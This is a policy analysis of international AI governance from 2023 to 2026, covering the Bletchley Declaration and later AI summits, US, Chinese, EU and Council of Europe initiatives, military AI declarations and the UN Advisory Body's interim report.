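The governments also left themselves plenty of discretion. They referred five times to working through, or alongside, existing forums. They noted twice that policies might depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and in five places they softened a sentence with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The most significant of these is their resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, which commits them to studying the risks but lets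 them decide whether to act.

The declaration does not name any of those existing forums. The governments welcomed cooperation on "codes of conduct" without mentioning the G7's, and they mentioned the UN only in connection with its Sustainable Development Goals. This may have made the text easier to sign, because China did not have to endorse a G7 document and the G7's members did not have to promise the UN anything.

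Still, the United States and China had both accepted, in one text, that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm. The UK government's announcement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), describes this as meeting the government's objective of a shared understanding of the risks. That seems fair as to the risks, but the countries agreed on much less about the need for action. New Zealand joined the agreement in October 2024.

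### The testing plan and the company policies

The EU, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the seven G7 countries supported the plan for testing new models. They announced it together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The full text is in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

The governments recognised "their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. Testers should look for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety, or that could do significant harm to society. The governments also planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared methods and eventually shared standards, and give results to other countries where the model would be used.

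Suppose a company trains a model in California and plans to sell it in Singapore. Under the plan, the US government would make sure someone outside the company tested the model. It might then share the results with Singapore, if it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Singapore would still be responsible for protecting its citizens, but it would depend on Washington for much of the information. A country outside the group, such as Kenya, might also receive results, since the text refers only to "other countries". But Kenya had no say in how the tests would work.

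In the Chair's Summary, Britain called this an agreement to "state-led testing", which is a little stronger than the text. The governments wrote that they would "plan" to collaborate and would invest "depending on their circumstances". They did not say what should happen if a model failed a test, or that a company must wait for the results before releasing a model. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding, despite the word "commit" in its headline.

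The plan did change who was supposed to judge safety. Sunak complained that until then only the developers had tested new models, and said governments should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. This plan went further than a general statement about risk. It was probably easier to agree among allies, because the governments expected to exchange findings about national security, which the United States would hardly have wanted to share with China.

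Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each published their own safety policies on 27 October, the same day Britain published a guide to emerging safety practices. The companies' policies were separate from what the summit agreed. The other participants discussed them on 1 November and pressed all frontier developers to publish more, but did not sign or approve them. Mistral and xAI, which joined the testing plan, were not among the seven companies.

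### The institute and the scientific report

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and Britain launched it at the summit. The institute was to test new models and research AI safety, starting by preparing an evaluation process in time for the models due out in 2024. It grew out of a taskforce in which the government had already invested £100 million.

The institute was also Britain's alternative to early legislation. In his speech Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" a technology it did not yet fully understand, and would first build the expertise to assess it. He was proud that companies had "trusted" Britain with privileged access to their models, but such access is weak because it depends on the companies' goodwill. Harris announced an American institute on 1 November, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts both institutes among the summit's major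 tangible outcomes. They were more concrete than anything in the declaration, since both governments now had to hire people and carry out tests.

The scientific report was closer to an international project. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN-backed body that assesses climate research for governments. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) sets out the mandate. Bengio's team would summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI and suggest priorities for new research, but would not recommend policies. The countries at the summit and some partners would nominate an advisory panel, and Britain would provide the staff.

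This narrow remit allowed every country represented, including China, to support the report. The statement's list of countries also includes Mexico, which is not on the declaration's list. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme there, thought the report could do for AI what the climate panel does for its field, as long as it worked faster. Bengio's group published an interim version in time for the next summit, and the project continued as the International AI Safety Report.

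Britain also linked the report to the UN. Bengio already sat on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, and under the mandate the report's analysis would "inform the activity" of the UN Advisory Body. The UN did not have to respond to the report and had no role in choosing its authors.

### What the participants put off

Britain listed eight "more ambitious policies" in the Chair's Summary, which participants agreed to take up again at later summits:

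- turning voluntary commitments into law or regulation in due course, with common safety standards that scientists can measure;
- presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, either for all current models or above a certain level of capability;
- letting governments test models early in training, and developing tools to forecast what a model will be able to do;
- setting limits on how often a system may fail or behave unexpectedly;
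- testing AI in the place where people use it, with an infallible off-switch for systems in critical infrastructure;
- deciding how to treat open-source models, which may be riskier but also help innovation and transparency;
- acting against the use of AI to interfere with elections;
- making sure that as many people as possible benefit from AI and have protection from its harms.

The last few are closer to topics than to policies. The second would have been the biggest change, because a developer would have to make its case before release, and a government could refuse. The summary does not name the countries or companies that proposed or resisted these measures, so we can't tell whether any had wide support. On the first, "multiple participants" thought that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal basis.

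### The UN, the G7 and the OECD at Bletchley

The declaration does not name the other forums, but the Chair's Summary discusses them at length. Participants hoped that Bengio's report would complement the work of the UN Advisory Body, the Global Partnership and the OECD. They welcomed the "potential role" of the UN Advisory Body, praising its diverse and expert membership and its plan to make recommendations on international governance. Their support was vague, which is understandable because the body was only a week old.

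Britain and other countries welcomed the G7's Hiroshima principles and code, and participants expected the two texts to "establish a baseline" for frontier AI developers. The OECD was to provide evidence and policy guidance, including on interoperability, and several countries looked forward to its revised AI recommendation. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had the broadest international reach of any such text, according to the summary.

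Britain, the summit's host, saw the G7 as a source of rules for companies, the OECD as a source of analysis and the UN as an adviser with a wide membership. It encouraged the organisations to talk to one another but did not suggest putting any of them in charge. Guterres, in his speech on the second day, wanted a more central role for the UN.

It is unclear how far the other governments shared this view. Britain wrote the summary alone, and the word "participants" covers everyone from the Chinese delegation to the companies. The summary also lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative among other efforts that someone had mentioned, but this does not establish that China had accepted the G7 code as a baseline.

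### From safety to action and impact

Each host could shape its meeting around its own interests. CSIS observed after Bletchley that Britain had had considerable freedom to do so, and that South Korea and France would soon have the same opportunity. It added that France was investing in its own AI industry and favoured open-source models.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They kept the invitation list from Bletchley and again invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The leaders of the ten countries behind the testing plan, and the EU, signed a declaration that covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. Twenty-seven countries and the EU supported a ministerial statement, which China did not sign. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, made new voluntary safety commitments.

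France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, fifteen months after Britain started the series at Bletchley. About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

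India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the four summits in the global south. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive move from discussing hazards to spreading AI's benefits around the world, and reports hundreds of thousands of visitors, whereas Britain had planned for 100 people. The participants wrote in the preamble to their declaration that AI's promise is best realised only when humanity shares its benefits. The Embassy of India in Belgrade published the text as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

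The United States and China both supported the Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as supporters. More joined later, and Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, gives a total of 91. The declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI but contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. Fortune (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

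The summit series gained about sixty supporters between Bletchley and Delhi, and regained the support of the United States after Paris. But governments agreed to less on frontier risk in the Delhi declaration than in the Bletchley one. Few governments have a reason to refuse a broad declaration about sharing benefits, whereas the eight policies postponed at Bletchley would have divided the participants.

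Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue, also in Geneva, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Rösti wanted to include developing countries and to connect the writing of rules more closely with science and practical uses. In August the Swiss government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the summit's aims. According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), the budget is about six million francs. The government has given equal weight to AI as a source of innovation and prosperity and to its reliable, responsible development, so safety will return to the programme.

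## What did the United States, China, the EU and others launch in 2023?

By the time ministers met at Bletchley Park, the United States and China had each launched international initiatives, and the EU was five weeks from agreeing on the terms of its AI law. The United States dealt first with companies and China with other states, while the EU was writing rules for anyone who sells or uses AI in its market.

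### America's voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises they had negotiated with President Joe Biden's administration. The promises were meant to ensure that AI products were safe before release, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023). The first was to have staff and outsiders red-team new models for misuse, harm to society and dangers to national security. Many AI companies already did this kind of testing, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

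The companies also promised to treat model weights as core intellectual property, to work on watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and to publish reports on what their systems could and couldn't do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released at the time.

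There was no penalty for breaking a promise. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, which in the United States has not happened. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. (Researchers later tried to measure how well the signatories had kept their word.)

The commitments had more influence abroad than their legal status would suggest. Seven weeks after the White House announced them, the G7's digital ministers listed ten draft principles, which included counterparts to each of the eight American commitments.

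| American promise, July 2023 | G7 draft item, September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Red-team models, inside and outside the company | 1. Safety measures before release |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | 2. Finding and reducing vulnerabilities after release |
| Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 3. Public reports on the same subjects |
| Share information on risks with governments and other companies | 4. Information sharing |
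| None | 5. Risk management plans and governance policies |
| Protect model weights, including against insiders | 6. Security controls, including against insiders |
| Watermark or otherwise identify AI-generated sound and images | 7. Watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content |
| Prioritise research on bias, privacy and other risks to society | 8. Research on societal, environmental and safety risks |
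| Build AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 9. AI for the climate crisis, health or education |
| None | 10. Technical standards |

The match is too close to be a coincidence. G7 officials probably used the American list as a starting draft, which fits Inflection's description of the G7 code as building on the commitments. That would also help explain why the large American developers welcomed the code so quickly, since they had already accepted most of it in July. The G7's own additions in September were the items on risk policies and standards.

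The White House wanted other governments to take an interest in the companies' voluntary commitments. In its fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it described them as a way to manage the risks of AI. It had consulted twenty governments about them, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and hoped the commitments would support Japan's work in the G7, Britain's summit and India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership. It mentioned the UN only to note that American officials were discussing AI there too.

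### Biden's executive order

Biden's executive order of 30 October gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, on subjects from civil rights to visas for AI researchers. Its most important requirement for frontier developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president demand information from industry. Companies training very large models would have to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights and the results of their red-teaming.

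Unlike the G7, the administration gave a number for "very large". Until officials settled on a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual additions and multiplications). A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days at full speed to reach that total. Probably no model on the market in October 2023 had been trained with that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because officials worried that such models could help people make pathogens.

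A company above the threshold had to report, but it didn't need permission to release its model. The reporting requirement was still binding on developers, which neither the G7 nor the Bletchley governments had attempted. Biden also told the State Department to lead efforts towards an international framework and to encourage allies to support commitments like those of the American companies. The accompanying fact sheet listed "ongoing discussions at the United Nations" after the G7, the British summit and the Global Partnership.

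The order lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and three days later told agencies to identify actions taken under it that they should undo. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but hadn't finished it. Some of the institutions survived, including the American AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

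### The White House Accord of 2026

Trump returned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term for AI in general, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

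The accord is about how companies supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. A developer's own staff would check its systems, an outside auditor would check the developer, and directors would have to review the results. The 2023 commitments were mostly about the models: what to test for, what to watermark and what to publish. A company could in principle meet every part of the accord and still release a dangerous model, though good auditors would make that less likely.

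The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the task force met the six companies in early December. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards. Because the companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, it is unclear what the auditors will check against at first.

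Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is fair. The companies in the 2023 scheme also promised outside testing without saying who would choose the testers.

It is unclear whether the accord will stay voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But the White House was also considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. No other government is a party to the accord, and the administration opposes UN governance of AI.

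### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

President Xi Jinping announced China's initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in a speech to the third forum of the Belt and Road, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects. A spokesperson said that AI's risks were hard to predict and required a global response (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The ministry's full text of the initiative, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is a page or two of suggestions to other governments, with no signatories, deadlines or legal force.

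Some of China's proposals would fit easily into a G7 document. China wants testing based on a system's risk, protection of personal data, less bias in training data, AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and continued human control over AI. But the G7 told developers in some detail how to do such things, while China left the detail to governments.

The parts about relations between states are more distinctive. China wrote that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. This was fairly obviously aimed at the United States, which had issued new limits on chip sales to China the day before. China also asked for AI technology to be available to the public under open-source terms, which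 would help countries that can't afford to train their own models.

China also suggested that anyone providing AI products abroad should respect the other country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. This could protect a small state from a foreign company that ignores its privacy rules, although it would equally support a government that makes foreign chatbots follow its censorship rules. China said it opposed using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, but it proposed no way to investigate complaints.

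China gave the UN a larger role than the United States did. Its initiative ended by supporting "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". Five days after the speech, China's ambassador to the UN sent the initiative to Guterres in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). China supported only discussions, however, and did not say what powers the institution should have or whether the UN should run it.

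### The new organisation in Shanghai

On 26 July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described the proposal as a response to the global south's call to close the digital divide. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but following those purposes does not make it part of the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the project as an effort to shape technology governance outside the UN system, which is quite different from discussing an institution within the UN framework.

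Guterres still supported the organisation. He attended the signing and the next day called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xinhua, China's state news agency, presented his remarks as praise, though the one about a handful of countries could also apply to an organisation with 29 members.

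The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Laos, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the agreement as a treaty. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total was 38. The members named here are all outside the G7, where the Hiroshima process is weakest.

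The organization's planned work includes harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia and several of its neighbours. The first two tasks overlap with the G7's plan of April 2023. If the two groups write different standards, a developer in Indonesia may have to choose between them or meet both. China Economic Review reports that Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, a more concrete offer than most that other governments made to such countries in 2023.

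The organisation isn't fully operating yet. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the text of its decision in Beijing Daily. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify and would continue setting the organisation up, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. It will be easier to judge how much the other 37 members care about the organisation once they have ratified the agreement and begun to pay for it.

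### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban some uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones, and for others require only a notice telling people that they were dealing with AI. By 2023 this approach had a gap, because a model such as GPT-4 has no single use. It can help a pupil with homework or help an employer sort job applications.

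The EU's governments and parliament argued about how to fill the gap until the last weeks of the negotiation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, all G7 members, proposed that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct, Reuters reported. The G7 had published a code of this kind a few weeks before. The parliament wanted binding duties and largely got them in the political agreement of 8–9 December, after three days of talks. The negotiators also aligned their definition of AI with the OECD's, which OECD members had revised a month earlier.

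Under the final law, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it trained on. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities. The EU presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Much of this resembles the G7 code, but the Act specifies who receives the reports and lets the Commission fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

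The AI Act has become lasting, binding law for developers, unlike the American commitments and order, China's initiative and the G7 code. (China also has binding domestic rules for providers of generative AI services, in force since August 2023.) The EU published its Act on 12 July 2024, and the duties have been starting in stages. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its staff updated in October 2026, gives the present timetable:

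| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement, including fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added in 2026, and the marking of AI-generated content by some systems already on sale before August |
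| 2 August 2027 | Each country must have a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two dates are later than the EU first planned. The original deadline for the listed high-risk uses was August 2026, so lawmakers put it off by sixteen months, and they gave regulated products an extra year. They did this in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. (EU governments gave it their final approval in late June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), although European Parliament Research gives the date of adoption as 29 May.)

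Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Under the Act, regulators presume that a high-risk system is lawful if it meets certain official European standards, so its developer doesn't have to work out what the law's general phrases require. The European standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and a second in August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The Commission hasn't yet asked for standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a code of practice, which is useful but doesn't carry the same presumption.

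Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the amendments as more cosmetic than real, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem. Someone who supports the original demands could also object to the delay, because people rejected for jobs by an algorithm must wait until December 2027 for protection. The duties on general-purpose models, which overlap most with the G7 code, started on time.

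The EU doesn't need other governments to agree to the AI Act. If a company in Toronto sells its model in Italy, the Act applies to it, just as Canadian law applies to an Italian company in Canada. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, presents the law as the first of its kind and a way for Europe to lead globally. The UN has no role in carrying out the Act, although the lawmakers cite UN conventions on the rights of children and of people with disabilities.

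### India's two chairs

India could influence the discussion in 2023 as both chair of the G20 and incoming chair of the Global Partnership. At the G20 summit in New Delhi in September, leaders reaffirmed the AI principles they had endorsed in 2019. They also promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that accounted for the risks, and said they wanted to use AI to help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. None of this is binding, but China, Russia and every G7 country accepted it.

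The Global Partnership on AI met in New Delhi from 12 to 14 December. Its ministers emphasised fair access to computing power and good data, and added farming to the partnership's priorities. Both are practical concerns for India, which has many languages and many small farms, and neither features much in the G7 code. India returned to the issue of access at its AI Impact Summit in 2026.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

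The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In 2023 it was already negotiating the first binding international treaty on AI. The negotiations took two years and included the EU and eleven non-member countries, according to CADE's *Council of Europe adopts first-ever international treaty on AI*. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

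The Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the text of the convention, which requires governments that join to make sure AI is used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must, for example, provide a way to complain when an AI system violates someone's rights, and assess whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium. An independent body in each country oversees compliance, and each government reports to the others within two years of joining.

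The treaty binds companies only indirectly. A government must apply it to its own agencies and to businesses acting for them. For all other businesses, the government can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The treaty excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It also mostly excludes systems still in development, so it usually wouldn't cover a frontier laboratory testing an unreleased model.

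The treaty still isn't in force, judging by the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the EU will apply the treaty's duties on private companies through the AI Act. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Even if all four arrived before the end of December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

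Other countries may join only by invitation and with the consent of every existing party. The treaty cites several UN human rights treaties but gives the UN no task. Georgia has signed both this treaty and the agreement on China's new organisation, so a government can evidently take part in both projects.

### Military AI

The G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration say very little about military uses of AI. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held a conference in The Hague on responsible AI in the military domain. About sixty governments, including those of the United States and China, supported a short, non-binding call to action, mostly for states to keep talking and to write national policies.

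The United States introduced its own political declaration at the same conference and relaunched it in November with the support of other governments. States that endorse it say their military AI will comply with international humanitarian law, that senior officials will oversee the riskiest uses, and that people will be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left that out. By late 2024 nearly sixty states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

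Support for the conference series has since weakened. Reuters reported that at the third meeting, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and that the United States and China did not. UN members had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and the Netherlands and South Korea later took the wider subject of military AI to the General Assembly.

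### The initiatives compared

| Initiative | Members | Legal force in December 2026 | Subject | Stance towards the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commitments, July 2023 | 16 companies | Voluntary | Testing, security and openness about new models | One of several places to discuss AI |
| US executive order, October 2023 | US federal agencies; developers of very large models | Revoked in January 2025 | Reporting to government, and AI policy generally | The same |
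| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies and the US president | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | The administration opposes UN governance of AI |
| China's initiative, October 2023 | China; open to all states | None | Equal rights, sovereignty, safety and access | Supports discussing a new institution within the UN framework |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Treaty; China has ratified | Standards, open source and training | Follows the UN Charter's purposes but is independent |
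| EU AI Act | 27 EU countries; companies selling there | Binding, in stages until August 2028 | Uses of AI by risk, and general-purpose models | No role for the UN |
| India's G20 declaration, September 2023 | G20 | Political promise | Innovation and development | AI should serve the UN's development goals |
| Council of Europe treaty | 21 signatories | Not in force; only the EU has ratified | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Cites UN human rights treaties |
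| US declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | Political promise | Military use of AI | Separate from the UN's talks on autonomous weapons |

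## What was the UN's own plan for AI?

In 2023, while the G7 and the American government were writing rules for companies, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked a group of experts, the UN Advisory Body, what kind of international institution AI needed. In September 2024 they recommended a scientific panel, a regular dialogue among governments, a small office in the UN Secretariat and four other projects. They did not recommend the sort of agency that Guterres had spoken of in July 2023.

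### The proposal and the Security Council meeting

Guterres first proposed an expert group on AI in 2020, as part of a plan for digital cooperation. He raised the idea again on 6 July 2023, at a UN conference on beneficial uses of AI, and urged governments to agree on "essential guardrails", according to Security Council Report.

Twelve days later the Security Council held its first meeting on AI, chaired by Britain. Britain asked members how the Council could detect the risk of AI making conflicts worse, and how the UN could use AI in its peace work. Security Council Report expected members to disagree about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI.

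At the meeting, Guterres gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already widely available, people could move AI tools around the world almost without trace, and private companies led the field. He still welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity, and named three possible models:

- the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites;
- the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel;
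- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research.

These bodies have very different powers, since an inspector can catch a government breaking a rule while a scientific panel can only report what researchers have found. Guterres did not choose between them, but he wanted the new entity to run whatever monitoring and governance mechanisms states agreed on, which goes well beyond assessing research. He called the advisory group "a first step".

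The governments' replies appear in the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Mozambique wanted an intergovernmental agreement to govern and monitor AI, and Gabon asked the UN to develop a regulatory framework with control mechanisms. The American delegate talked about cooperation with companies and a political declaration on military AI. Japan mentioned the Hiroshima AI process as a contribution to the global discussion. Russia objected to duplicating the General Assembly's work on autonomous weapons. China supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN in establishing guiding principles, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who briefed the Council, suggested that it consider a working group on AI. There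 was some support for a UN role in July, but the governments with the most advanced AI companies were not asking for a regulator.

### The members and their mandate

The Advisory Body's 39 members met online on 27 October, the day after Guterres appointed them. The United Nations later reported more than 2,000 nominations, up from the 1,800 on its earlier slides. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish official in charge of AI policy, and James Manyika, a Google executive. Gulf Business' *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023) also lists senior figures from OpenAI, Microsoft and Sony. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) includes the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and the director of a Russian university's AI centre.

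Members served in a personal capacity, which made agreement easier. The Emirati minister, for example, could support a recommendation without committing the Emirates to it. The technology executives were advising on institutions that might later constrain their employers. Campaigners had a similar worry about the companies at Bletchley, although the UN group had a much wider mix of members.

In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres asked the advisory body to work on international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and ways to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. He also asked it to consider how to link existing initiatives. Its preliminary recommendations were due by the end of 2023 and would feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. The United Nations' *UN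 Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023) gives summer 2024 as the deadline for the final recommendations.

### Guterres at Bletchley

A week after the launch, Guterres explained to the governments and companies at Bletchley Park why they needed the UN. He warned of present dangers from models released with little regard for safety, longer-term harm to jobs and democracy, and inequality. On inequality, he cited a report that ranked no African country in the top 50 for AI preparedness and 21 African countries in the bottom 25.

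Guterres said that AI's risks demanded new solutions, but that "they do not demand new principles". He thought governments should base their work on the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Organisations had already written more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, and broadly agreed, for example, that AI should be reliable and transparent, and that humans should oversee it and be able to shut it down. But Guterres saw "a real risk of incoherence and gaps" without global oversight.

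This criticism is fair, given how many governments published separate texts in 2023, but agreement on general principles doesn't settle much. Two governments can both want AI to be transparent while one requires companies to disclose their training data and the other treats that data as a trade secret. A coordinator could point out the conflict, but ending it would require an agreement between the two governments or a body with authority over both.

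Guterres promised only that the Advisory Body would consider how to link with the work of the EU and the G7. UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) reported a plan to "work in tandem" with them, but no such arrangement existed. Guterres said the group's first task was to study how governments had successfully governed other technologies.

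### The interim report

The Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after its first meeting. It found a "global governance deficit" and proposed five principles for designing new institutions:

- govern AI inclusively, for the benefit of everyone;
- govern it in the public interest;
- develop rules for AI together with rules for data;
- seek universal support, work through a network of existing institutions and involve people outside government;
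- base governance on the UN Charter, human rights law and commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

These do not really contradict what Guterres had said at Bletchley, since they concern the design of institutions and not how an AI system should behave. The Advisory Body then set out seven jobs that someone should do internationally and ranked them by how "hard" they were, meaning roughly how much authority an institution would need to do them.

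1. Assess regularly where AI is heading, and build scientific consensus.
2. Make different governance efforts compatible and ground them in international norms, through a global framework that governments would endorse at the UN.
3. Harmonise technical standards, safety rules and methods of managing risk.
4. Help people develop and use AI, including through liability rules and the testing of models across borders.
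5. Share data, computing power and expertise for the Sustainable Development Goals.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
7. Develop binding norms and hold those who break them accountable.

A small group of scientists could do the first job without having power over anyone, but the last would require governments to accept obligations and let someone else check that they meet them.

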